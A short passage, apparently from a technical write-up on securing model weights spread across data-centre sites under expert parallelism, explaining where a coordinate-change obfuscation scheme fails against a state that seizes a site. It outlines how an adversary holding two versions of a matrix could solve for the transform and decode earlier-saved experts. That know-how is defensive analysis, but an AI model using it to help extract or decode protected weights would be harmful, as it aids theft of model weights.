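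This protects against an attacker who collects the pieces one at a time. It doesn't protect against a state that seizes one site and wants only the weights there, because all the weights at the site at any given moment are compatible with one another. Changing the coordinates of the whole residual stream between rearrangements also wouldn't protect experts that pass through a foreign site during load balancing, because under expert parallelism the site has a full copy of the attention weights. If a matrix $A$ becomes $T^{-1}A$ after the change, a state that saved both versions can solve for $T$ and convert every expert it saved earlier.
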